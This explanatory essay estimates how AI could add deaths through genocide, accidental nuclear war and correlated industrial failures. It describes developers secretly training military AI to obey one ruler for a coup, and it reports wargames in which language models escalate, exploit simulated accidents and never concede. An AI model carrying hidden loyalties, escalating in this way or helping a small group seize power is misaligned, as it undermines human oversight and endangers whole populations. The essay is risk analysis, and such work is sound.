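Scholars have studied the number of perpetrators most closely in Rwanda. *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?* (Straus, 2004) estimates 175,000 to 210,000, or 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men. Straus asked 210 convicted prisoners how many people had joined their attacks. The average was 22 from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government, and he judged that genocide took place in about 5,850 cellules, which gives roughly 129,000 people. He then allowed for soldiers, militias and people who joined on other days. Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell matched the records of about 1.6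 million trials in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (2023) and counted 229,000 to 234,000 people convicted of violence. Some other estimates exceed 400,000.

Most of these people probably killed nobody. Straus's prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they would account for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths. The other deaths would then be the work of 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots, who would have killed about 19 people each. The prisoners had reasons to understate what they did, so the killing may have been less concentrated than this. In the court records, 11% of people accounted for a quarter of the violent crimes, though a single crime could involve many deaths.

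Treblinka needed far fewer people on site. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Treblinka*, 25 to 35 German officials ran the killing centre with the help of 90 to 150 auxiliary guards. That is at least 5,000 deaths per official or guard. This ratio excludes the police who emptied the ghettos, the railway workers, and the Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to remove the bodies. *Nazis, German Perpetrators, and Their Motivations* describes the genocide as a whole as requiring the active and tacit consent of millions.

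Much of the death toll in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge came from starvation, overwork and other causes that did not require anyone to shoot. *UCLA demographer produces best estimate yet of Cambodia's death toll* (Medical Xpress, 2015) gives a range of 1.2 million to 2.8 million deaths, or 13% to 30% of the population. Heuveline, who made the estimate, notes that any total depends on which non-violent deaths one attributes to forced labour, displacement and restrictions on food and medicine. Researchers for the tribunal that tried Khmer Rouge leaders estimated 1.75 million to 2.2 million deaths, of which 800,000 to 1.3 million were violent (O'Toole, 2010, *KRT releases demographic survey results*).

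Secrecy mattered most for controlling the victims. The staff at Treblinka built a fake railway station with a wooden clock and told arrivals that they were at a transit camp. In Warsaw, similar deceptions kept many Jews believing, until it was too late, that they could avoid deportation. The outside world knew more. In June 1942 the BBC broadcast a report that the Germans had killed 700,000 Jews in Poland, but the killing went on for almost three more years.

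### How AI could loosen these limits

In the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans relied on local people to tell them who was Jewish. In Rwanda, identity cards stated the holder's ethnic group, so men at roadblocks could identify victims by checking their papers. A government today could infer religion, ethnicity or political loyalty from phone records, faces and contacts, without help from local people. An article in E-International Relations describes a possible system of "automated genocide" that would combine such surveillance with targeting software and autonomous drones.

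How many deaths better identification would add depends on how many people would otherwise have survived by hiding. The historian Christian Gerlach estimates that 200,000 Jews survived the Holocaust in hiding. If the Germans had found and killed all of them, the death toll would have been about 3% higher. The increase could be much larger for a group that is harder to identify, such as supporters of a banned party.

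Mistaken identification could also add deaths. Suppose a regime targets a group of one million people in a country of 50 million, and uses software that finds 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950,000 members of the group and 490,000 other people. About a third of those flagged would be misidentified, and a regime bent on mass killing might accept that error rate even though a court should reject it.

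Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding each time, could carry out killings that soldiers might refuse to. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns that facial recognition and other sensor data would let these weapons single out people by perceived ethnicity, sex or religious dress. It also says that one person could use them in very large numbers, which is why some people class certain types as weapons of mass destruction.

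The war in Ukraine has weakened the objection that swarms of these weapons cost too much, and are made too slowly, to compete with existing means of mass killing. Ukrainian factories made about two million drones in 2024, most of them cheap and steered by people. If a regime had 2.5 million autonomous drones at $500 each, and one in five killed somebody, it could kill 500,000 people for $1.25 billion. Rifles would cost much less, so a regime would gain most from the drones if its soldiers were unwilling to shoot.

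Propaganda can recruit people who would otherwise not take part in the killing. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with good and poor reception of a radio station that called for the killing of Tutsi, and attributed about a tenth of participation to its broadcasts. AI could write a different message for every listener and produce false evidence of an enemy plot. But propaganda's effect is easy to overestimate, since the radio study implies that about nine in ten participants would have joined without the station. *Of Code and Consequence* examines the difficulty prosecutors could have in attributing AI-generated incitement to anyone.

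AI may also make punishment less likely. Human Rights Watch argues that courts would struggle to hold an operator criminally liable for the unpredictable actions of a machine that the operator could not understand. The Lemkin Institute, which works to prevent genocide, fears that algorithmic targeting could mechanise genocide in ways that existing systems of accountability cannot address. If fewer people did the killing, there would also be fewer potential witnesses. These obstacles to punishment would protect leaders less, because a ruler who used software to kill a group would still have ordered the killing.

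### Has the need for cooperation restrained rulers?

No ruler can kill a million people alone. He needs soldiers, police, clerks and engineers, any of whom might refuse, warn the victims or join a revolt. If AI systems did these jobs, he could ignore human objections. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about war, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the attacker's casualties and so makes fighting politically easier.

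The historical record gives this argument only partial support. German units rarely had trouble finding enough men to shoot Jewish civilians, even though those who refused faced light punishment or none. But the 3,000 men of the mobile killing squads were too few to murder all the Jews of the occupied Soviet Union, so Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, added 21 police battalions. The shooters' distress did not save the victims, but it was one reason the SS turned to gas.

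Refusal saved many more people when it came from those who controlled a territory or an institution. Bulgaria deported 11,000 Jews from land it had occupied, but opposition from prominent Bulgarians stopped deportations from the country's pre-war territory. The Danish resistance helped most of Denmark's Jews reach Sweden. Hungary's government, by contrast, cooperated after Germany invaded in March 1944, and the two states deported 437,000 Jews in eight weeks. In Rwanda, Straus found one commune under government control, Giti, where no genocide took place.

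So replacing the men who fire the guns might add fewer deaths than replacing the governors, generals and officials who can block a campaign. A seizure of power could remove all of those who can block it at once. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group carry out a coup with little human help. For example, a head of state might insist that military AI systems obey him personally, or a developer might secretly train such loyalty into systems that the army later buys. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, an order that machines loyal to the plotters would have followed.

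A seizure of power need not lead to mass killing, and most dictators have not killed on the scale of the Khmer Rouge. Much would depend on what the new rulers wanted, but they would face less internal opposition if they chose to kill, and they might need their subjects less. In mid-1942 Nazi leaders decided that by the end of the year only 300,000 Jews should remain alive in the General Government, a German-run part of occupied Poland. They wanted those 300,000 for forced labour, and mostly spared only people who worked in arms production. Most of those people were killed later, but the delay gave some a chance to outlive the regime. A government with automated factories would not need forced labour, so it would have no economic reason to delay the killing.

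A ruler using AI would still need some people. Human workers still maintain the chips, power supplies and data centres that AI systems run on, and could sabotage them. Developers can also train models to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the restraint lost when AI replaces people, unless the ruler controls the training.

### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The Chinese authorities have used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to choose people for investigation in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. It combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records. In 2019, researchers who reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform found that it flagged lawful behaviour to officers, such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door.

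According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training" and placed another 706 under criminal detention. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detentions of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity.

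China says that it acted lawfully against terrorism and extremism, that the centres provided vocational training, and that all the trainees had completed their courses by the end of 2019. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications. Common estimates of the number detained are a million or more, but people outside China dispute the figure. They also dispute whether the treatment of the Uyghurs amounts to genocide, and those who say it does rely largely on measures to prevent births. There is no public evidence of killing on the scale of the cases in the table. Xinjiang is therefore evidence that a state can use software to select members of a minority for mass detention, but we can learn little from it about whether the state would then kill them.

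### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The Israeli military has said publicly that it uses AI tools to help produce targets. The dispute is over how much it left to these tools and how carefully people checked their output. *Killer Robots* (Pousadela, 2025) repeats the best-known claim, that algorithms generated kill lists of up to 37,000 targets in Gaza. The figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

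The officers described a system called Lavender that rated how likely each resident was to belong to an armed group. They said it was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would mean 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. They also said an officer might spend only 20 seconds on each name. Early in the war, commanders reportedly allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without the military's records.

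Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 deaths by October 2025, but no public record shows which strikes followed a software recommendation. Even by the officers' account, people decided how many civilians a strike could kill, and that decision may have added more deaths than the software's errors did. Faster target selection would still have let commanders order more strikes under those limits. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejected the finding as false and says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people. Both the charge and the denial concern the intent of Israel's leaders, which evidence about Lavender alone cannot establish.

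### Were means ever the limit?

The Rwandan genocide is a good reason to doubt that better technology would make much difference. A government study whose accuracy Straus could not verify attributed 38% of the killings to machetes, 17% to clubs and only 15% to firearms. The organisers had cheap weapons and plenty of people to use them. The killing ended when a rebel army defeated them. The Allies' victory ended the Holocaust, and Vietnam's invasion ended Khmer Rouge rule. On this view, whether leaders want to kill and whether anyone can stop them matter far more than the tools they have.

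This is a strong argument against the idea that AI would cause genocides by itself, but a weaker one against the claim that AI could raise the death toll, because every limit on past killers left some survivors. Better weapons could also delay the defeat that ends the killing. The Rwandan government lost its war in about 100 days, and an army that held out longer would have had more time to hunt for survivors. Leaders' intentions may also depend on their means, because some of them may have rejected mass killing as too likely to provoke a mutiny.

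The same tools can also help prevent or punish atrocities. *How AI can either exacerbate or prevent genocides* considers both possibilities at each of Gregory Stanton's ten stages of genocide, which range from classifying people into groups to denial. Software has already helped document atrocities. The count of convicted Rwandans, for example, depended on a program that matched names across trial records. Investigators might also recover a targeting system's logs and learn who approved each strike. The evidence for the Holocaust includes hundreds of thousands of pages of German documents, many of them about transports and gassings.

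AI could provide earlier and more detailed warnings of mass killing, but warnings save lives only if others act on them. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, told his superiors that an informant had described preparations to kill Tutsi. They refused to let him seize weapons, and the genocide began three months later. A government, by contrast, can use AI surveillance against a minority as soon as it has the software.

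### What would an estimate of added deaths require?

There seems to be no published estimate of how many deaths AI would add to genocide and mass killing by states. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores several scenarios from 1 to 10 on their likelihood and their chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He considers a global, permanent totalitarian regime less plausible than a catastrophic war. He says the scores come from initial intuition and judgement, and they can't be converted into numbers of deaths.

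An estimate would need a base rate for mass killings above a set death toll, and separate figures for how much AI changes the chance that one begins and how many people it kills. It would also have to subtract the deaths that AI prevents through warnings and stronger defences. The base rate is hard to choose. Cambodia, at the tribunal's lower figure, and Rwanda, at 500,000 deaths, together account for 2.25 million deaths, an average of about 44,000 a year between 1975 and 2025. AI would have to raise that by 27% to match the 12,000 extra deaths a year that Righetti attributes to AI help with epidemics. If the count begins in 1980, after the Khmer Rouge fell, the average drops to 11,000 a year and AI would have to more than double it. Both averages would be higher if they included other mass killings.

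Past averages also leave out the chance that AI creates a new kind of regime. Suppose a country of 100 million people has a 2% chance over ten years of a seizure of power that would have failed without AI, and that one in 20 such regimes kills a fifth of the population, a share within the range of estimates for Cambodia. That adds 2,000 expected deaths a year. If the whole world faced the same odds, the figure would be 164,000 a year. Historians could help check the one in 20 by counting how many past coups and revolutions led to mass killing, but they have no comparable record for the 2%.

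## Could an AI error start or widen a war?

A state can go to war because its leaders believe something false. In accidental escalation, a machine or a person does something that no leader ordered, such as firing a missile by mistake. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act deliberately without realising that the other side will treat the act as a reason to fight. An AI error could cause either kind, and because nine states have nuclear weapons, the worst outcome could be billions of deaths.

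### From an error to a war

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. An AI system that combines satellite, radar and communications data could make a similar mistake, and an officer might find its conclusion harder to question.

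An attack alarm is much more persuasive during a crisis. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If leaders in a crisis already think the chance of an attack that day is one in 100, the same alarm should make them 99% sure. Their initial estimate could easily be too high, and a false alarm would then seem to confirm it.

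An error in an intelligence summary spreads more slowly. An analyst asks a language model what some documents show, the model fills a gap with a false claim, and the summary goes to people who never see the documents. As more officials repeat the claim, it may look better supported, although nobody has added evidence.

Time pressure makes any of these errors harder to catch. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. People make mistakes under such pressure even when their computers are right. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

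Automated forces could react to each other before any commander understood what was happening. Two hostile navies might program their drones to return fire. If one drone mistook a manoeuvre for an attack, dozens of vessels could be fighting within a minute. Trading software contributed to a similar chain reaction on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but hostile navies have no shared authority that could stop both sides.

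Leaders may also fight because of what they expect a rival's AI could do. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to be able to strike back after an attack, which is why states hide missiles on submarines and lorries. A government that believed, even wrongly, that a rival's AI would soon find all its hidden missiles might let local commanders launch without approval, or attack while it still could. China is already developing the ability to launch missiles on warning of an attack, which would protect them from a first strike but leave less time to discover that a warning was false.

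### The reported near miss with a Chinese ship

The best-known example of a faulty summary comes from a single CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 18 September 2026). An alarming intelligence report had reportedly circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It was about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

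The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account. A Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot details from the ship's manifest, along with other public information and classified intercepts. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, which went out to the military. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they examined the intelligence more closely, just before the operation was due to begin.

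All of CNN's sources for the incident are unnamed. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

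Nobody appears to have confirmed the story independently. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* relies on CNN, and the newsletter Big Technology repeats the claims without naming CNN, so the many retellings add no evidence. The claim that the false report "almost started a war" comes from one source. The Indian Express attributes that remark and the words "entirely false" to two different people, while Israel National News attributes both to the same person. The evidence that a chatbot's error set off a real military operation is therefore reasonable but unconfirmed, and the evidence that war was close is much weaker.

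In 1993 American officials made a similar error without AI, and it did not lead to war. They wrongly claimed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, inspectors found nothing, and the dispute ended in Chinese protests. A boarding by armed troops in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, but most confrontations between nuclear powers end without fighting.

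AI could make these errors more frequent. The Indian Express reports that the Pentagon plans to give advanced AI tools to three million military and civilian staff, and that American agencies have no single set of rules for using them. Some intelligence officials told CNN that analysts were under growing pressure to produce reports quickly. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but there is no public count of these errors or of how many were caught in time.

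### What language models do in wargames

Researchers have also tested how language models act when they play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models controlled eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. Every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. The games rarely ended in nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

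In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models made at least 268 nuclear moves, about two in five of all moves, counting threats and signals as well as strikes. Their opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of these moves. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and no model ever withdrew or made concessions.

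GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of its games. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer.

Payne also simulated accidents. The program occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told that the move was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Some models then tried to benefit from the accident, reasoning that it made them look reckless and therefore frightening.

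Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice instead of having them play against each other. Their eight models answered multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could turn nuclear. Varying the countries and wording, and running every question five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Every model recommended nuclear use itself in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

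Even a low rate of nuclear recommendations could matter over many decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use 1.9% of the time. If each answer were independent, a model with that rate would have a more than one in six chance of recommending nuclear use at least once in a crisis with ten decisions. The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once might never learn that the model could give a different recommendation.

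The country the models were advising also had a large effect. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so it isn't necessarily bias.

Simulated play is weak evidence about what a real command would do. Nobody dies in a simulation, and every one of Payne's games had a winner, which a large nuclear war might not. His 21 games are too few to measure how often a rare event happens. The multiple-choice questions left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Payne cites a finding by Lamparth and colleagues that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an earlier US–China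 wargame without nuclear options.

The framing of the task affects whether a model takes part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that the paper also found some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

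These experiments are more useful as a warning about AI advice than as a forecast of war. They show that a model's answer can change with a deadline, a different language or a second attempt. They don't test for factual mistakes like the one in the reported ship incident, and a model with no tendency to escalate could still help start a war by misidentifying a cargo.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

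The most widely cited estimates come from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. They combined immediate deaths with the effects of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests.

| War | Weapons | Immediate deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons each | 27 million | 255 million |
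| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons each | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons each | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The number of immediate deaths depends heavily on the targets. In a 2019 simulation, Princeton researchers estimated that a war between NATO and Russia would kill 34 million people in the first few hours, excluding later deaths from fallout. They assumed that both sides would attack military forces before cities.

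The famine figures are much more disputed. They assume that international food trade stops, and more people would survive if governments fed them crops that now go to animals. The main scientific dispute is about how high the smoke would rise. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a war with 100 weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks. Robock and others replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburban area with too little to burn. A later study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the height of the smoke depended on how much fuel the city contained.

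Past fires support both sides. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 stayed low, contrary to some predictions. But smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further. The smallest war in the table would kill tens of millions of people if Reisner's team is right, and could kill almost ten times as many if Xia's team is right. RAND found no plausible way for nuclear war to cause extinction, but that finding is compatible with any of these tolls.

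### A small change in a small probability

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear specialists and superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

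An example shows how much that effect could matter. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.2% a year without AI errors. Suppose also that AI causes one incident a year as serious as the reported ship incident, and that one in 100 such incidents leads to fighting between nuclear powers. If one in 500 of those fights becomes nuclear, AI raises the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.2% to about 0.202%. If one in 50 does, the chance rises to about 0.22%.

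| Deaths in the war | Added expected deaths a year, if the chance rises to 0.202% | Added expected deaths a year, if it rises to 0.22% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 | 6,000 |
| 300 million | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| 3 billion | 60,000 | 600,000 |

The results differ by a factor of 1,000, although both probabilities would round to 0.2%. AI would only have to raise the chance of a war that kills 300 million people from 0.2% to 0.204% to match the 12,000 extra deaths a year that Righetti attributes to AI help with epidemics. No historical record could reveal a change that small. If AI lowered the chance by the same amount, the change would be just as hard to detect, and the figures in the table would be lives saved.

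### Could AI make war by mistake less likely?

There is a good case that AI could reduce the risk of a war started by mistake. In the earlier example, the warning system gave a false alarm about once every 27 years. If AI cut that rate tenfold without missing more attacks, there would be one about every 270 years. AI might also compare data from several sensors faster than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide. In intelligence work, software that linked every claim in a summary to the original document would make an invented cargo easier to notice.

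AI could also help with arms control. Inspectors have more satellite images than they can examine, and a system that picked out new missile silos or unusual activity at a test site would make cheating harder to hide. A government that could verify its rival's promises would have less reason to assume the worst. But the same tools could help an attacker find mobile missile launchers, which might weaken deterrence.

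It is difficult to prove in advance that AI will improve warning of an attack. No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so developers have to train and test a warning system on simulated attacks. An enemy or a third party could also deceive the system with false signals. The benefits therefore depend on using AI as an additional check. If a government removes a radar station or a human analyst because the software seems reliable, it may lose its only means of catching a mistake.

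### Promises to keep humans in charge

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. A North Korean law of September 2022 requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system, though it doesn't say that AI would carry out the strike.

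In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No treaty requires this, and other countries would find it very hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a state would be unlikely to let a rival examine the software in its nuclear command system.

The promises also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who personally orders a strike because of an AI system's false warning has kept the promise. In CNN's account, people also made the decisions about the Chinese ship, but they relied on false intelligence and didn't know at first that a chatbot had helped produce it. Requiring analysts to label AI-generated findings, and someone to check the original evidence before forces move, would have addressed that mistake more directly.

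## What would an industrial-style AI accident look like?

Faulty software can also kill many people in peacetime, without anyone intending harm. The deaths could happen all at once, after a failure in one chemical plant, power grid or aircraft. Or a widely used AI model could make the same small error in thousands of places, causing deaths so scattered that nobody connects them. Other technologies have a long history of sudden disasters, and researchers have argued for decades about whether good management can prevent them.

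### Are such accidents inevitable?

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to fail in this way because their parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. The complexity lets small faults combine in ways no designer foresaw. Tight coupling means each step follows so quickly that operators have little time to stop a fault from spreading.

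According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a normal accident differs from an ordinary breakdown in that the operators can't understand the events that lead to it. Extra safety equipment may not help, since every new device can interact with the others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few disasters, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists five principles that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew from this work: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise. In practice, staff treat small errors as warnings, and the person who knows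 most about a problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that an AI system in a high-risk job and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation.

Neither side can easily prove its case. Perrow's theory doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so a good safety record never refutes it. A good record is also weak evidence of safety, because an organisation that has a catastrophe once every ten years on average has a 5% chance of going 30 years without one. The disagreement matters because Perrow's view implies that people should not build some systems, while his rivals' view implies that they should run them better.

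### Bhopal and the 737 MAX

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction raised the pressure in the tank, and gas escaped over the crowded neighbourhoods nearby. Managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the tank cool. The flare tower for burning off escaping gas was awaiting repair, and the scrubber for neutralising it could not handle so much. The company said the water got in through sabotage, while other investigators said it came from workers washing nearby pipes. The state government attributed 3,787 deaths to the gas, and some estimates exceed 15,000.

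Perrow himself did not consider Bhopal a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he concluded that it involved serious management failures and was not an inevitable result of the technology.

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX began with faulty data from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the MAX feel like earlier 737s to pilots. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down in certain conditions, and it could act on data from that one sensor. A congressional report, as summarised by AirInsight, found that Boeing expected pilots to correct any malfunction, although they were largely unaware that MCAS existed. Boeing also failed to classify the software as critical to safety, which would have brought closer scrutiny from the Federal Aviation Administration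 (FAA).

Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond after MCAS activated wrongly, according to Fortune (2020). The company was rushing to compete with a new Airbus, and WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* describes intense pressure on Boeing staff to control costs and stay on schedule.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX gave false readings, the plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared a change. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts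 failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that neither crew had responded as Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would. The FAA required MCAS to use two sensors before the MAX could fly again, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

### What carries over to AI

MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense, but an AI system could fail for the same reasons. Its designers might rely on a human to step in without testing whether anyone could do so in time, or they might let it take control based on one unreliable input. Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI is prone to normal accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives his reasons: AI systems are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers have rivals to beat and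 goals that compete with safety.

At a chemical plant like the one in Bhopal, a company might use an AI system to schedule maintenance at the lowest cost. The system postpones work on the refrigeration unit in March and on the flare tower in April. Each delay is within the rules, and no engineer reviews the two delays together.

Such an accident would be harder to learn from than the MAX crashes. Investigators could read the rules in MCAS, see that it depended on one sensor and require a second. The behaviour of a large AI model comes from billions of numerical values, so there may be no single rule to correct, and retraining to remove one error can introduce others. High-reliability methods also depend on staff who understand their equipment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI developers need to go beyond these methods, because most AI researchers don't understand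 how to reduce the overall risk from AI.

AI has two safety advantages over industrial technology. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from every customer within hours if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Software also contains no poison or fuel, so the death toll depends on what people let it control.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI tool to decide which patients need urgent care, and each tool has a 1% chance of mishandling a new illness. If the tools fail independently, about ten hospitals will mishandle it, and the chance that more than 30 will is less than one in a million. If every hospital uses the same model in the same way, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will mishandle the illness and a 99% chance that none will.

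Insurers worry about this because they can absorb one large claim more easily than thousands at the same time. A hurricane also causes many claims, but it has an outside trigger and a strength that insurers can measure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that a faulty update to an AI model has neither, and simultaneously reaches every business that uses the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80% of the market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). It adds that most developers of AI applications keep a backup with another provider. This helps when a model goes offline, but much less when it gives a plausible wrong answer, because nobody knows to switch.

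The backup may also make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. Using one model to check another is therefore less reliable than it seems. When models graded each other, they accepted wrong answers that they would also have chosen.

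Two models may agree without sharing a flaw, however. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if some questions are harder, models will tend to fail on the same ones. Kim and his co-authors partly avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong, but two models may still choose the same wrong answer because it is especially plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how plausible each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more errors than plausibility would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing was most alike averaged 0.167 and the least alike averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models therefore seems to help, though the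 study used exam questions rather than decisions about hospital patients.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that versions of a program written separately by human programmers can also fail together.

### A small error in 100 million uses

If a model adds a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each time somebody uses it, 100 million uses would cause about 1,000 deaths. Use on this scale is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people.

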